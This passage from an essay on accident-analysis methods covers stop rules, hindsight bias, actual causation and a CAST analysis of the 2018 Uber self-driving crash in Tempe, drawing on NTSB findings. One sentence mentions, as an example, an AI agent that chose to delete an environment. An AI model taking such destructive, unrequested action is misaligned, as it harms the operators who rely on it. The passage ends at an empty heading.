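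The analyst may fill a gap in the evidence with an assumption, as long as they label it as one on the graph. Ladkin says a beginner using his group's software can produce a passable first analysis within two hours. He also admits that the method gives limited help in choosing remedies, because it doesn't sort factors into technical, human and organisational ones. The method also doesn't determine where the analyst should stop. Ladkin defines a root cause as a necessary factor with no further factors behind it under the analyst's stopping rule, and he asks analysts to state that rule and give reasons for it.

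### The stop rule

Every cause has earlier causes, so an analyst could keep tracing them back for ever. Rasmussen observed in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that finding the causes of an accident afterwards depends on a pragmatic "stop-rule". Leveson lists reasons why analysts stop where they do. They may have reached a familiar kind of event, a departure from a standard, or something they know how to correct. They may have run out of information, or they may have found a politically acceptable answer and prefer not to look at one that would embarrass the organisation.

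Rasmussen also suggested that analysts often stop at an operator because it is hard to continue the chain "through" a human. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* reports that analyses in healthcare quite commonly stop at human error. AI models present a similar obstacle, since explaining why "Kiro chose to delete the environment" is at least as hard as explaining why "the driver misjudged the gap".

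The usual advice is to stop at a cause that someone can control. Lean Blog gives the example of an analyst who keeps asking why somebody was late for work and eventually arrives at the rotation of the Earth. This is good advice for preventing accidents, but people control different things. The warehouse manager can hang a blind but can't rewrite the robot's software, so the useful chain ends at the sunlight for the manager and at the missing requirement for the manufacturer.

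Ending an event chain at a convenient point can lead to more deaths. In June 1972, a cargo door opened on an American Airlines DC-10 flying over Windsor, Ontario. The plane lost part of its passenger floor and the control cables that ran through it, but the pilot managed to land. According to Leveson, US investigators and a subcontractor's engineers recommended changes to the aircraft's design, but the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and settled for a change that would stop handlers from forcing it. In March 1974, the cargo door of another DC-10 opened near Paris, its floor also collapsed, and 346 people died. The handler's action in 1972 may well have been a necessary link in the chain, but so was a design in which losing a door could disable the controls.

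### Missing events, links and conditions

The choice of the first event can change who appears to be at fault. When US forces shot down two of their own army helicopters over Iraq in 1994, the official chain of events included the helicopter pilots' failure to switch to the required radio frequency. Leveson cites an independent account that found the US commander had made an exception for helicopters. A chain that includes this earlier exception shows the pilots following orders.

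Analysts can also agree on the events but disagree on what connects them. In 1995, the pilot of an American Airlines flight near Cali, Colombia, asked to approach via a radio beacon called Rozo, then typed "R" into the navigation computer. The letter selected a different beacon, and the plane turned towards mountains and crashed. Leveson gives seven possible explanations for why the pilot typed "R" after asking for Rozo, including that the pilot was rushed, that the chart didn't match the computer, and that there was no international standard for navigation databases.

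Leveson's most serious objection is that a chain tends to leave out conditions and management decisions that develop over years. Her main example is the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed at least 2,000 people. A chain might begin with a worker who washed pipes without a safety disk to back up the valves. Water then leaked into a tank of toxic chemical, the tank's contents reacted, and gas escaped over the city. This chain leaves out that the plant had switched off the refrigeration unit to save money, and that managers had raised the temperature alarm's threshold from 11 to 20°C to account for this. It also leaves out the halving of the maintenance and operating staff, and a safety audit two years earlier whose recommendations nobody carried out.

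Leveson argues that if the worker had inserted the disk, something else would have set off an accident. A similar but less serious leak the year before makes this plausible, though nobody can prove it. If Leveson is right, the missing disk passes the but-for test as a cause of the leak that night, but not as a cause of an eventual disaster at that plant.

The objection applies more strongly to the five whys than to Why-Because Analysis, which can include a condition such as a disconnected refrigeration unit. But neither method prompts the analyst to examine the budget.

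### Hindsight and root cause seduction

People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable the ending was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in experiments published in 1975. Participants who had been told the outcome of a historical episode rated that outcome as more likely than participants who hadn't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

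An event chain makes this worse, because it shows only the path that led to the accident. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* uses the example of Comair Flight 5191, which took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. The runway was too short and unlit. The crew believed that lights were out all over the airport, so the darkness was a less obvious warning to them than it seems in hindsight. Their chart also didn't show the current route to the correct runway. The slides advise investigators to assume that people were doing something reasonable, and to ask why it made sense at the time. In the warehouse, an investigator might write that the worker "failed to check for robots", when she had perhaps stepped into that aisle thousands of times and the robots had always stopped.

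The same slides warn of "root cause seduction", the appeal of believing that an accident has one root cause. This belief gives an organisation the illusion of control and leads it to correct one symptom after another while similar accidents continue. The warehouse could hang its blind, end its investigation and have a similar accident a few months later when dust covers another robot's lens.

### Why the but-for test can't rank causes

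An incident may have no main cause. *The Field Guide* (Dekker, 2017) rejects the idea of a root or primary cause, because accidents result from several factors that are "each necessary and only jointly sufficient". The glare, the missing rule and the worker's step into the aisle were all necessary. The but-for test shows only whether a factor was necessary, so it cannot show that one necessary factor mattered more than another.

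The test also fails when there are two sufficient causes. Suppose the camera's cable had snapped just as the sun came in. The robot would still have been blind without the glare, because of the snapped cable, and it would still have been blind with an intact cable, because of the glare. So neither passes the test, although something clearly blinded the robot.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl addressed such cases in *Causes and Explanations* (2005), which defines "actual causation", meaning what caused a particular event on a particular occasion. The analyst first writes down how the factors depend on one another:

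- blind = glare OR broken cable
- collision = blind AND worker in path AND no stop rule

Roughly, a factor is an actual cause if changing it would change the outcome while the analyst holds certain other factors fixed, possibly at values they didn't actually have. If the analyst supposes the cable was sound, the collision depends on the glare, so the glare was a cause. By the same reasoning, so was the cable. The full definition limits which factors the analyst may hold fixed, since otherwise almost anything could count as a cause. In 2015 Halpern proposed a simpler version, in which the other factors must keep their actual values. Under that version, the glare and the cable together are the cause, and each is part of it.

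These definitions are more reliable than the but-for test at identifying causes, but they don't rank the causes either. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock later suggested grading causes by how abnormal they are, which matches how people usually talk. But the robot's manufacturer may think it abnormal to leave a loading door open, while the warehouse staff do it every afternoon. Giving each factor a numerical share of the responsibility requires still more assumptions.

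### When an event chain is enough

Even critics of event chains need a timeline. Wood and Allford recommend working out the chronology first, then the direct causes, then the underlying causes, using a different method for each stage if necessary. Leveson designed the CAST method to go beyond event chains, but it still includes a step for setting out the events closest to the loss.

For simple physical failures, the event chain may be most of what an investigator needs. Leveson discusses a pressurised tank that rusts, weakens and bursts. Engineers can break this chain by coating the metal, making it thicker or fitting a disk that gives way before the tank does, and she agrees that these fixes work well. Even here, she points out that financial pressure could lead a company to ignore its own plan to lower the operating pressure as the tank ages.

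An event chain is also quick to produce. On the evening of the accident, the warehouse manager has to decide whether the robots can run the next day. The timeline and a few but-for questions are enough to justify closing the west door and keeping robots out of aisle 6 in the late afternoon. Finding out why the robot had no rule for a white image takes longer, and the answer matters to every other warehouse that uses the same model.

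## Analysing the control structure: the 2018 Uber crash worked through

Leveson's *STPA Handbook* explains that accidents like the warehouse robot's can come from unsafe interactions between components that all worked as designed. She developed a theory to account for such accidents and a method for investigating them called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). The analyst asks which limits on behaviour should have kept people safe, who was supposed to enforce them, and why enforcement failed.

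### Constraints and control

Leveson calls such a limit a safety constraint. For example, the robot must not move when it can't see. A more reliable camera would not have enforced this constraint, because the camera was working. In *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2024), she therefore urges engineers to enforce constraints on a system's behaviour instead of concentrating on preventing failures.

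Physical devices such as interlocks can enforce a constraint, as can procedures such as training and maintenance, and social controls such as regulation, insurance and workplace culture. These examples come from *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, a summary of Leveson's CAST handbook by the software developer joelparkerhenderson.

Thomas (2020), an engineer at MIT, describes the theory's basic unit, the control loop. A controller, which may be software, a person or an institution, gives commands to whatever it controls and receives feedback about the results. It chooses commands using a process model, which consists of its beliefs about the current state of things or, in software, the stored estimates it acts on. The warehouse robot's process model represented the aisle as empty, and driving on was the correct command for an empty aisle.

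A control structure is a map of these loops, showing who or what controls whom, by which commands, and with what feedback. MIT OpenCourseWare advises analysts to start with the physical event and add controllers as needed to explain why the existing controls were inadequate. Its analysis of the Comair crash lists no failures in the aircraft and moves from the crew to the airline, the air traffic controllers, the airport, the federal aviation regulator and the company that published the airport chart. That company's process model included the mistaken belief that its software always alerted an analyst when new airport data arrived.

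CAST has five parts. Walsh and Schulker (2025), in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, give them in this order:

1. Assemble the basic information.
2. Model the control structure.
3. Analyse the role of each component in the loss.
4. Identify flaws in the control structure as a whole.
5. Create a programme of improvements.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed its own driving software in the car. An Uber employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary.

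Except for the later prosecution, the facts and findings about the crash below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB did not organise its investigation around CAST, so the wording of the safety constraint, the map of controllers and the division into five parts come from applying CAST to the NTSB's facts. Another analyst might draw the map differently. What each controller believed is also mostly inferred, because the NTSB recorded many decisions without the thinking behind them. Stanton's *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (2019) applied CAST and seven other methods to this crash eight months before the NTSB adopted its report.

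### Part one: assemble the facts

The loss was Herzberg's death. The hazard, meaning the dangerous state that led to it, was a test car travelling towards a person without slowing or steering away in time. Walsh and Schulker found that this kind of hazard, a failure to keep a minimum separation, led to many of the deaths, injuries and cases of property damage in a sample of 100 AI incidents. The constraint could be that a test car must avoid people on the road, even when its software misjudges what they are.

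The road was dry and had street lighting. The car was travelling at about 44 mph in a 45 mph zone, and Uber allowed testing at night and at speeds up to 45 mph. The crash therefore happened within the software's operational design domain, the conditions in which Uber had declared it fit to operate. Investigators found no mechanical defect, and the software reported no sensor failure.

The car's log and the video from its inward-facing camera give this sequence:

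| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Path it predicted for her | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | None | None | Operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar first detects Herzberg, about 350 feet ahead |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Herzberg has just entered that lane, about 243 feet ahead |
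| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around her is no longer possible; a one-second delay in braking begins |
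| About 1 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Delay ends; an alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Operator takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software detected Herzberg 4.4 seconds before it recognised an emergency, but in that time it never determined that she was crossing the road. It predicted an object's path from the object's previous positions and from a goal that it assigned to that type of object. It normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along the lane, but it gave an unknown object no goal and treated it as stationary.

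Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the previous positions and treated the object as new. Only the sequence of Herzberg's positions showed her moving across the road, so each reclassification erased the best evidence that she was crossing. When the software kept one classification long enough to predict her movement, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane.

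In an emergency, Uber's software suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than Uber allowed. The operator got no warning when the delay began. After the delay, the software braked as hard as Uber's limits allowed only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

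Removing the delay alone would have made only a small difference. Uber limited how fast braking could build up to 5 metres per second squared per second. Under that limit, a car that starts braking 1.2 seconds before impact loses roughly ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or 8 mph. It would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39. The software needed to detect the danger earlier or brake more sharply. After the crash, Uber changed the path prediction, removed the delay and raised the limit on how fast braking could build up from 5 to 20.

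The Volvo came with factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's installation switched both off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said that the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands.

Volvo's factory system would probably have saved Herzberg or made the impact much less severe. Volvo later simulated the crash with the system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, however, and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car's speed was also at the very top of the range in which the system could respond to pedestrians, about 43 mph. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing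 organisation, reproduced the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot.

### The missing requirement for jaywalkers

The NTSB found that "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". This is a specification gap, because Uber had not required the software to expect people to cross outside crosswalks. "Environment" here means the physical surroundings and other people, so the environmental trigger was Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk.

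The NTSB's report explains the gap in two slightly different ways. In one passage, it says the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. In another, it says the software could identify pedestrians but did not assign a goal of crossing to those away from crosswalks. The software might still have predicted the crossing from a person's movement, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

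On the second explanation, the missing goal led to the crash only because the software also failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and discarded her earlier positions. Discarding the positions was part of the design, so it belongs with the specification gap. Failing to recognise her could be an implementation fault if Uber's requirements called for reliable recognition in those conditions. The NTSB doesn't quote any such requirement, and it describes recognising objects as a challenging task for any automated driving system.

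Uber could not reasonably call the trigger unforeseeable. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber's training department used motorised dummies on a closed course to train operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, a situation that the software design left out.

### Part two: model the control structure

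At least five controllers had some power to enforce the constraint.

| Controller | What it controlled | How | Feedback, and what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | The car | Steering, throttle and brakes | Lidar (laser ranging), radar and cameras; earlier positions lost at each reclassification |
| Operator | The car and the software | Taking over by steering, braking or accelerating | Her view of the road, and alarms; no alarm at the start of an emergency |
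| Uber's managers | The software's design and the operators | Design rules, training, staffing and a ban on phones | Test data and in-car video; supervisors rarely watched the video |
| Arizona | Companies testing on its roads | Executive orders and the power to suspend testing | No application or safety plan from companies that kept a person in the car |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator | Vehicle manufacturers and developers | Safety standards, action on defects, and guidance | Voluntary safety reports, which NHTSA did not assess for adequacy |

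These controllers had very unequal power. BTW Media, a technology news site, points out that Uber's division had the broadest direct control of the test. The division chose the routes, the maximum speed, the number of people in the car and how often supervisors checked the video.

CAST still needs a stop rule, because the analyst has to decide when to stop adding controllers. Volvo could be added, since it enabled Uber to switch off the factory braking. The city of Tempe could be added too, because the median next to the crash site had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a pathway, alongside signs telling people not to cross. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on. Investigators never found out how Herzberg reached the median, so they couldn't tell whether the bricks had influenced her.

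### Part three: analyse each controller

For each controller, the analyst sets out its responsibility, what it did, what it believed, and why that belief seemed reasonable at the time.

**The driving software** was responsible for detecting and avoiding people, but it neither braked nor steered away in time because its process model contained a stationary object or a vehicle in the next lane until 1.5 seconds before impact. The question of what seemed reasonable applies to the software's designers. Vehicles and bicycles usually do follow their lanes. Uber also said it had introduced the braking delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The danger was real, since a car that brakes suddenly may be hit from behind. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB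 doesn't attribute those collisions to false alarms.

**The operator** was responsible for watching the road and the software, with her hands near the wheel and her foot over the brake. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, although Uber banned phone use. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data contradict this. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

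The operator may have believed that the car would either handle a hazard or warn her. Her experience supports this inference. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned her that the software was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. Nothing in that experience would have shown her that in an emergency the alarm might come only 0.2 seconds before impact.

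The NTSB describes the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails, and says research consistently finds that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. This explains a good deal, but she had put the phone in place before the car left the garage, so her attention did not simply drift during a dull trip. She still chose to do something prohibited, though complacency may have made it seem safe to her.

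**Uber's managers** were responsible for running the tests without endangering the public. In September and October 2017, they reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. They let the software drive with Volvo's emergency braking off. They had no safety division or dedicated safety manager, and the head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, did the safety manager's job as well.

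The NTSB found that Uber's strategy assumed an attentive operator would recognise a hazard and take over in time, and Uber had some reason to assume this. Operators had at least three weeks of training, including practice with emergencies, and had to pass a written test and a driving test. In 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents, another vehicle had struck Uber's car, which could have made the software look safer than it was. The second crew member was officially there to note unusual events on a laptop, and a new tablet made this easy enough for one person. Uber said that moving from two crew members to one allowed it to increase the number of test cars.

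But the second person was also an extra pair of eyes, and an operator would be less likely to watch television with someone else in the car. The managers also had evidence against their assumption. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule by checking in-car video. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation, so other operators probably broke the rule without being caught. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.

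**Arizona** was responsible for how people and companies operated vehicles on its roads. On March 1, 2018, 17 days before the crash, its governor ordered companies testing cars with nobody inside to submit a written statement. The state required no statement or application if a person was in the car. It apparently believed that this person made a test car about as safe as an ordinary one. A licensed driver is the main control in an ordinary car, but Uber's operator had a different job, because she had to stay alert for a rare failure while the car did everything else.

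Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. The state still had no approval process when the NTSB published its report, so other companies could test there the way Uber had.

**NHTSA** was responsible for federal vehicle safety standards. It had no standards for automated driving software, and its guidance listed 12 safety areas with little detail on how to address them. Developers could choose to send it a report assessing their own safety, but NHTSA did not approve these reports. Uber submitted its first one in November 2018, more than seven months after Herzberg's death.

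The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote in a statement attached to the board's report that NHTSA wanted to advance the technology without squelching innovation. NHTSA may have believed it was too early for standards because nobody was selling such cars yet. The NTSB itself accepted that a standard measure of how well software perceives the road would be difficult to create. But people in Tempe were already sharing the road with these cars, and even without such a measure, NHTSA could have required companies to explain how they would manage the risks of testing.

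### Part four: find flaws in the structure as a whole

These decisions look easier to defend separately than together. If an attentive operator can take over, it is tolerable to suppress braking for a second, switch off Volvo's system, or test software that doesn't expect jaywalkers. Uber relied on one operator to make up for all three, then removed the colleague beside her. Arizona relied on her too, because its requirements were looser when somebody was in the car. This dependence on one distractible person is obvious in a map of the whole structure but missing from a timeline of the last six seconds, which shows only that she looked away.

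Nobody at Uber had the job of assessing these risks together. The NTSB called this an inadequate safety culture, noting that Uber had no safety plan, had no staff with a background in safety management and enforced its policies inconsistently. For example, Uber's rules required a drug test after a crash, but nobody asked the operator to take one, even though her supervisor came to the scene. A police expert found no sign that she was impaired, so the missing test doesn't help explain the crash, but it does suggest that Uber's staff didn't reliably follow its written rules.

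Feedback was missing at nearly every level. The software didn't alert the operator when it detected an emergency and held back the brakes. Uber recorded its operators on video but seldom watched the recordings, and neither Arizona nor NHTSA had a safety plan from Uber to examine. Uber's operator training covered jaywalkers, but its software had no matching requirement. A full CAST analysis would cover how the training and software departments communicated, which would require interviews that the NTSB's report doesn't describe.

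Federal and state oversight also left a gap. NHTSA traditionally regulates vehicles, and the states regulate drivers. In Uber's car, software drove while a person supervised it, and neither government examined whether the combination was safe.

Human supervision can also fail in other kinds of AI system. Walsh and Schulker apply CAST to a health system that used a model to select patients for extra care. The health system automatically enrolled patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th for evaluation. The model predicted future insurance costs as a stand-in for medical need, and it gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. Doctors could have corrected some of these errors, but they trusted the model or showed a similar bias. Unlike Uber's operator, they were not distracted, so monitoring their attention would not have helped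 those patients.

### Part five: recommend changes

CAST recommendations are meant to strengthen control throughout the structure. Uber had made several such changes by the time it resumed testing in December 2018. The software now considered that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk, and it kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed. It could also brake hard to reduce the impact of a collision it couldn't avoid. Engineers changed the frequency of Uber's radars and set rules for which system had priority, so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Two people rode in each car. If the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, a camera system alerted that person and a supervisor.

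Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software and reported that the car would have recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The result is plausible, but Uber was testing its own work. It had also changed several things at once, so the simulation can't show which change mattered most. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the braking delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, where conditions were easier than on Mill Avenue.

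The NTSB made six recommendations. It asked NHTSA to make the safety reports compulsory and to evaluate them. It asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review each application. It asked the national association of motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same. It asked Uber to finish setting up a formal system for managing safety.

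The control structure suggests changes that the NTSB did not recommend. The software could warn the operator as soon as it detects an emergency, instead of a second later. A company could also be required to repeat its risk assessment whenever it removes a safeguard, and to check in particular whether the remaining safeguards all depend on the same person. Such a review in the autumn of 2017 might have kept the second crew member in the car, or at least led Uber to watch its videos. The CAST summary by joelparkerhenderson also calls for a named person to carry out each recommendation and for feedback on whether it worked.

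### Comparison with the NTSB's probable cause

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving software because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, and it attributed all three to the company's poor safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

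CAST produces much the same list of people and organisations but doesn't put one of them first. It also gives more prominence to NHTSA and to the software's failure to allow for jaywalkers. The NTSB described both at length but left them out of its formal statement of cause, unless the phrase "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures" at Uber was meant to include the software failure. Yet two of the six recommendations are addressed to NHTSA.

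The human-factors website Visual Expert calls the NTSB's conclusions "highly surprising", given that the agency accepted the evidence that people are bad at monitoring automation. One argument for the NTSB's choice is that the operator was the last person who could have prevented the crash, probably would have done so if she had been watching, and was breaking a rule she knew about. However, the but-for test can't rank causes, and other factors pass it about equally well. Herzberg would probably have survived if Uber had left Volvo's braking on, or if Uber's software had predicted her path.

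In all six of its recommendations, the NTSB asked organisations to control testing better. None concerns the operator's conduct, so they fit the contributing factors more closely than the probable cause. Landsberg agreed with the report but called the crash "predictable and avoidable", and he applied the phrase "automation complacency" to Uber's decision to remove the second crew member as well as to the operator. The order of the causes may not have mattered much for preventing another death, because the recommendations were sensible anyway. It probably mattered more for public opinion, since a reader who saw only the first sentence would learn about the phone but not the braking.

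### The prosecution

The criminal case went to the prosecutor of neighbouring Yavapai County because the office in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had a conflict of interest. In March 2019, she announced that she had found no basis for criminal liability for Uber as a company. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

In 2020, a grand jury in Maricopa County charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors did not charge any Uber managers or engineers.

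The case against Vasquez was straightforward because video and phone records showed one person neglecting a clear duty. Many people at Uber made the decisions about braking, staffing and supervision, and proving that any one of them had committed a crime would have been much harder. Still, the only person convicted had no say in the software's design or the size of the crew. The decision not to charge Uber also came eight months before the NTSB published its findings about the company's safety culture.

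## Whether systems-theoretic analysis finds more, and whether analysts agree

The CAST analysis of the Tempe crash produced findings close to the NTSB's. An investigator choosing a method would want to know whether CAST usually finds causes that other methods miss, whether a second analyst using it would find the same causes, and whether its recommendations prevent accidents. The evidence is strongest on whether analysts agree and weakest on whether the recommendations prevent accidents.

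### The methods and their users

For *What do applications of systems thinking accident analysis methods tell us*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues searched four databases for journal articles published between 1990 and July 2018. They found 73 that applied one of four methods to real accidents.

- **HFACS** (43 articles), the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, has the analyst sort errors into about 19 categories, from unsafe acts up to organisational influences. It grew out of James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when the holes in several layers of defence line up.
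- **AcciMap** (20) is a chart of factors and the links between them, usually on six levels from equipment up to government. It comes from Rasmussen's work.
- **STAMP** (6) is Leveson's theory of accidents as failures of control, which analysts apply through CAST.
- **FRAM** (4), the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, looks at how ordinary variations in everyday work can combine into an accident.

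Six articles is a thin record for CAST, though the review left out books, conference papers and industry reports.

Underwood (2013), in *Examining the Systemic Accident Analysis Research-Practice Gap*, reviewed the literature and interviewed 42 safety professionals to find out why working investigators seldom use systems methods. He found that researchers didn't explain the systems approach clearly or consistently, and that there were open questions about validation, analyst bias and the lack of guidance. He also had six trainee investigators work through a simulated accident and then analyse their evidence with STAMP, which didn't meet their need for a usable method or clear diagrams. The sample was very small, and the study predates Leveson's 2019 CAST handbook.

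CAST may also be quicker than its reputation suggests. *Accident Analysis Benchmarking Exercise* (Allford and Wood, 2021) describes a trial run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in which volunteer teams applied 18 methods to past accidents. One team analysed the 2005 fire at the Buncefield oil depot in England with both CAST and AcciMap, and reported that CAST took days and AcciMap weeks. But the teams worked mostly from finished investigation reports, so these times exclude interviews and the search for documents. Only six of the 11 teams completed the exercise.

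### Whether systems methods find more

The AcciMap studies in the review listed 40 factors on average, ranging from seven to 71. These counts mean little by themselves, because an analyst can easily split one factor into three. The level at which the factors lie is more informative. In the 16 studies that Hulme and colleagues could compare, analysts found an average of 13.4 factors among physical processes and people's actions, but only 3.2 in government policy and budgeting. So although AcciMap charts have a row for government, analysts mostly found causes close to the accident. Most causes may lie there, but nearly all these analysts relied on official reports and could hardly have found a budget decision that the original investigators hadn't asked about.

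Underwood compared AcciMap, STAMP and a model based on Reason's Swiss cheese model by using each to analyse a train derailment at Grayrigg, in the north of England. He concluded that the Swiss cheese model could also support a systems analysis, and that practitioners who use it may not be as far behind as some advocates of systems methods suggest.

In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2023) accuses Leveson of misrepresenting the Swiss cheese model as a row of dominoes with a single root cause. Reason in fact traced errors by front-line staff to conditions in the organisation, some of which may have lain dormant for years. Hopkins does not object to Leveson's own approach, which he calls very similar to Reason's. He was writing for a volume in Reason's honour, but the diagrams he reproduces from Reason's 1997 book support him on this point. The approaches still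 differ in that Reason's model looks for defences that failed or were absent, while CAST also covers accidents like the warehouse robot's, in which every part worked as designed. Even there, an analyst could call the missing stop rule an absent defence.

CAST's advantage is therefore clearer over the five whys than over a good investigation of an organisation. The best evidence that it adds something comes from another team in the European trial, which studied a 2014 accident at Shell's plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. CAST raised many questions that the accident report didn't answer, and the team could only speculate about why the plant's safety management was poor. The team thought these questions would have guided the original investigation. If so, investigators should draw the control structure while they can still interview people. (Leveson herself was among the trial's contributors.)

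### Whether analysts reach the same causes

In April 2014 the ferry Sewol capsized off South Korea, killing more than 300 people. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four published analyses of the disaster, two using AcciMap and two using STAMP. The causes in the two STAMP studies overlapped by 65 percent, and those in the two AcciMap studies by 38 percent. The overlap between the two methods was as low as 8 percent.

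The review by Hulme and colleagues includes two AcciMap studies of the Sewol, presumably the same two, with 29 and 28 factors. The two lists were therefore almost equal in length, though they shared well under half their factors.

These percentages are rough, because each method's figure comes from a single pair of studies. *Four studies, two methods and one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2017), an earlier version of the comparison, gave 61 and 31 percent. The figures probably changed because it is hard to decide whether two differently worded causes are the same. That difficulty also makes the 8 percent less alarming than it looks, because a factor on an AcciMap and a flaw in a control loop are different kinds of item.

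A more controlled test used the Tempe crash. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) reports on workshops in Queensland, Australia, where researchers trained safety professionals in AcciMap, CAST and a newer method called AcciNet. The participants spent an hour analysing the crash with each method and repeated the analyses four weeks later. Thirty people completed both rounds.

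The researchers gave the participants a list of factors for each method (17 for CAST and 37 for AcciMap) and, for CAST, a finished control structure, so the participants didn't have to discover any causes. They placed each factor on the structure and then classified it or, with AcciMap, drew links between factors.

To compare two analyses, the researchers counted the choices that appeared in both (hits, H), those that appeared only in the first (false alarms, F), those that appeared only in the second (misses, M), and the options that both left out (correct rejections, C). They combined the counts into one score:

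(H × C − F × M) / √((H + F)(H + M)(C + F)(C + M))

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Among ten of the more experienced participants, the median score between two people was 0.49 for CAST, 0.34 for AcciNet and 0.31 for AcciMap. The average score between each person's first analysis and their second, a month later, was between 0.47 and 0.49 for all three methods. CAST users therefore disagreed with one another about as much as they disagreed with their own earlier analyses, so differences in background can't fully explain the disagreement.

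CAST scored best, but the comparison was somewhat uneven because a shorter list of factors and a ready-made diagram give analysts fewer ways to disagree. In a real investigation, analysts also have to find the factors and draw the structure themselves, which would probably lower the scores. But only two of the 30 participants rated their knowledge of CAST as medium or high before the training, and more experienced users might agree more often.

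The AcciMap results are less encouraging for settling disputes over causes. People placed factors on the chart fairly consistently, but in the second round they repeated only about 36 percent of their own links between factors, and most disputes over blame are about those links. The same article describes a healthcare study in which three teams drew 15, 31 and 21 links for one case. The teams agreed more on the factors closest to the event than on organisational ones.

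Analysts can agree and still be wrong. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021), in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, compared participants' results with an expert analysis and judged the validity of all three methods unsatisfactory. Because the expert analysis is also a judgement, the study tested only how closely trainees matched experts.

An organisation could ask two people to analyse an incident separately and then look at where their findings differ. Those differences show where to go back to the evidence. Merging the two lists of findings is less useful, because it keeps both people's mistakes along with their discoveries.

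### Whether the recommendations prevent accidents

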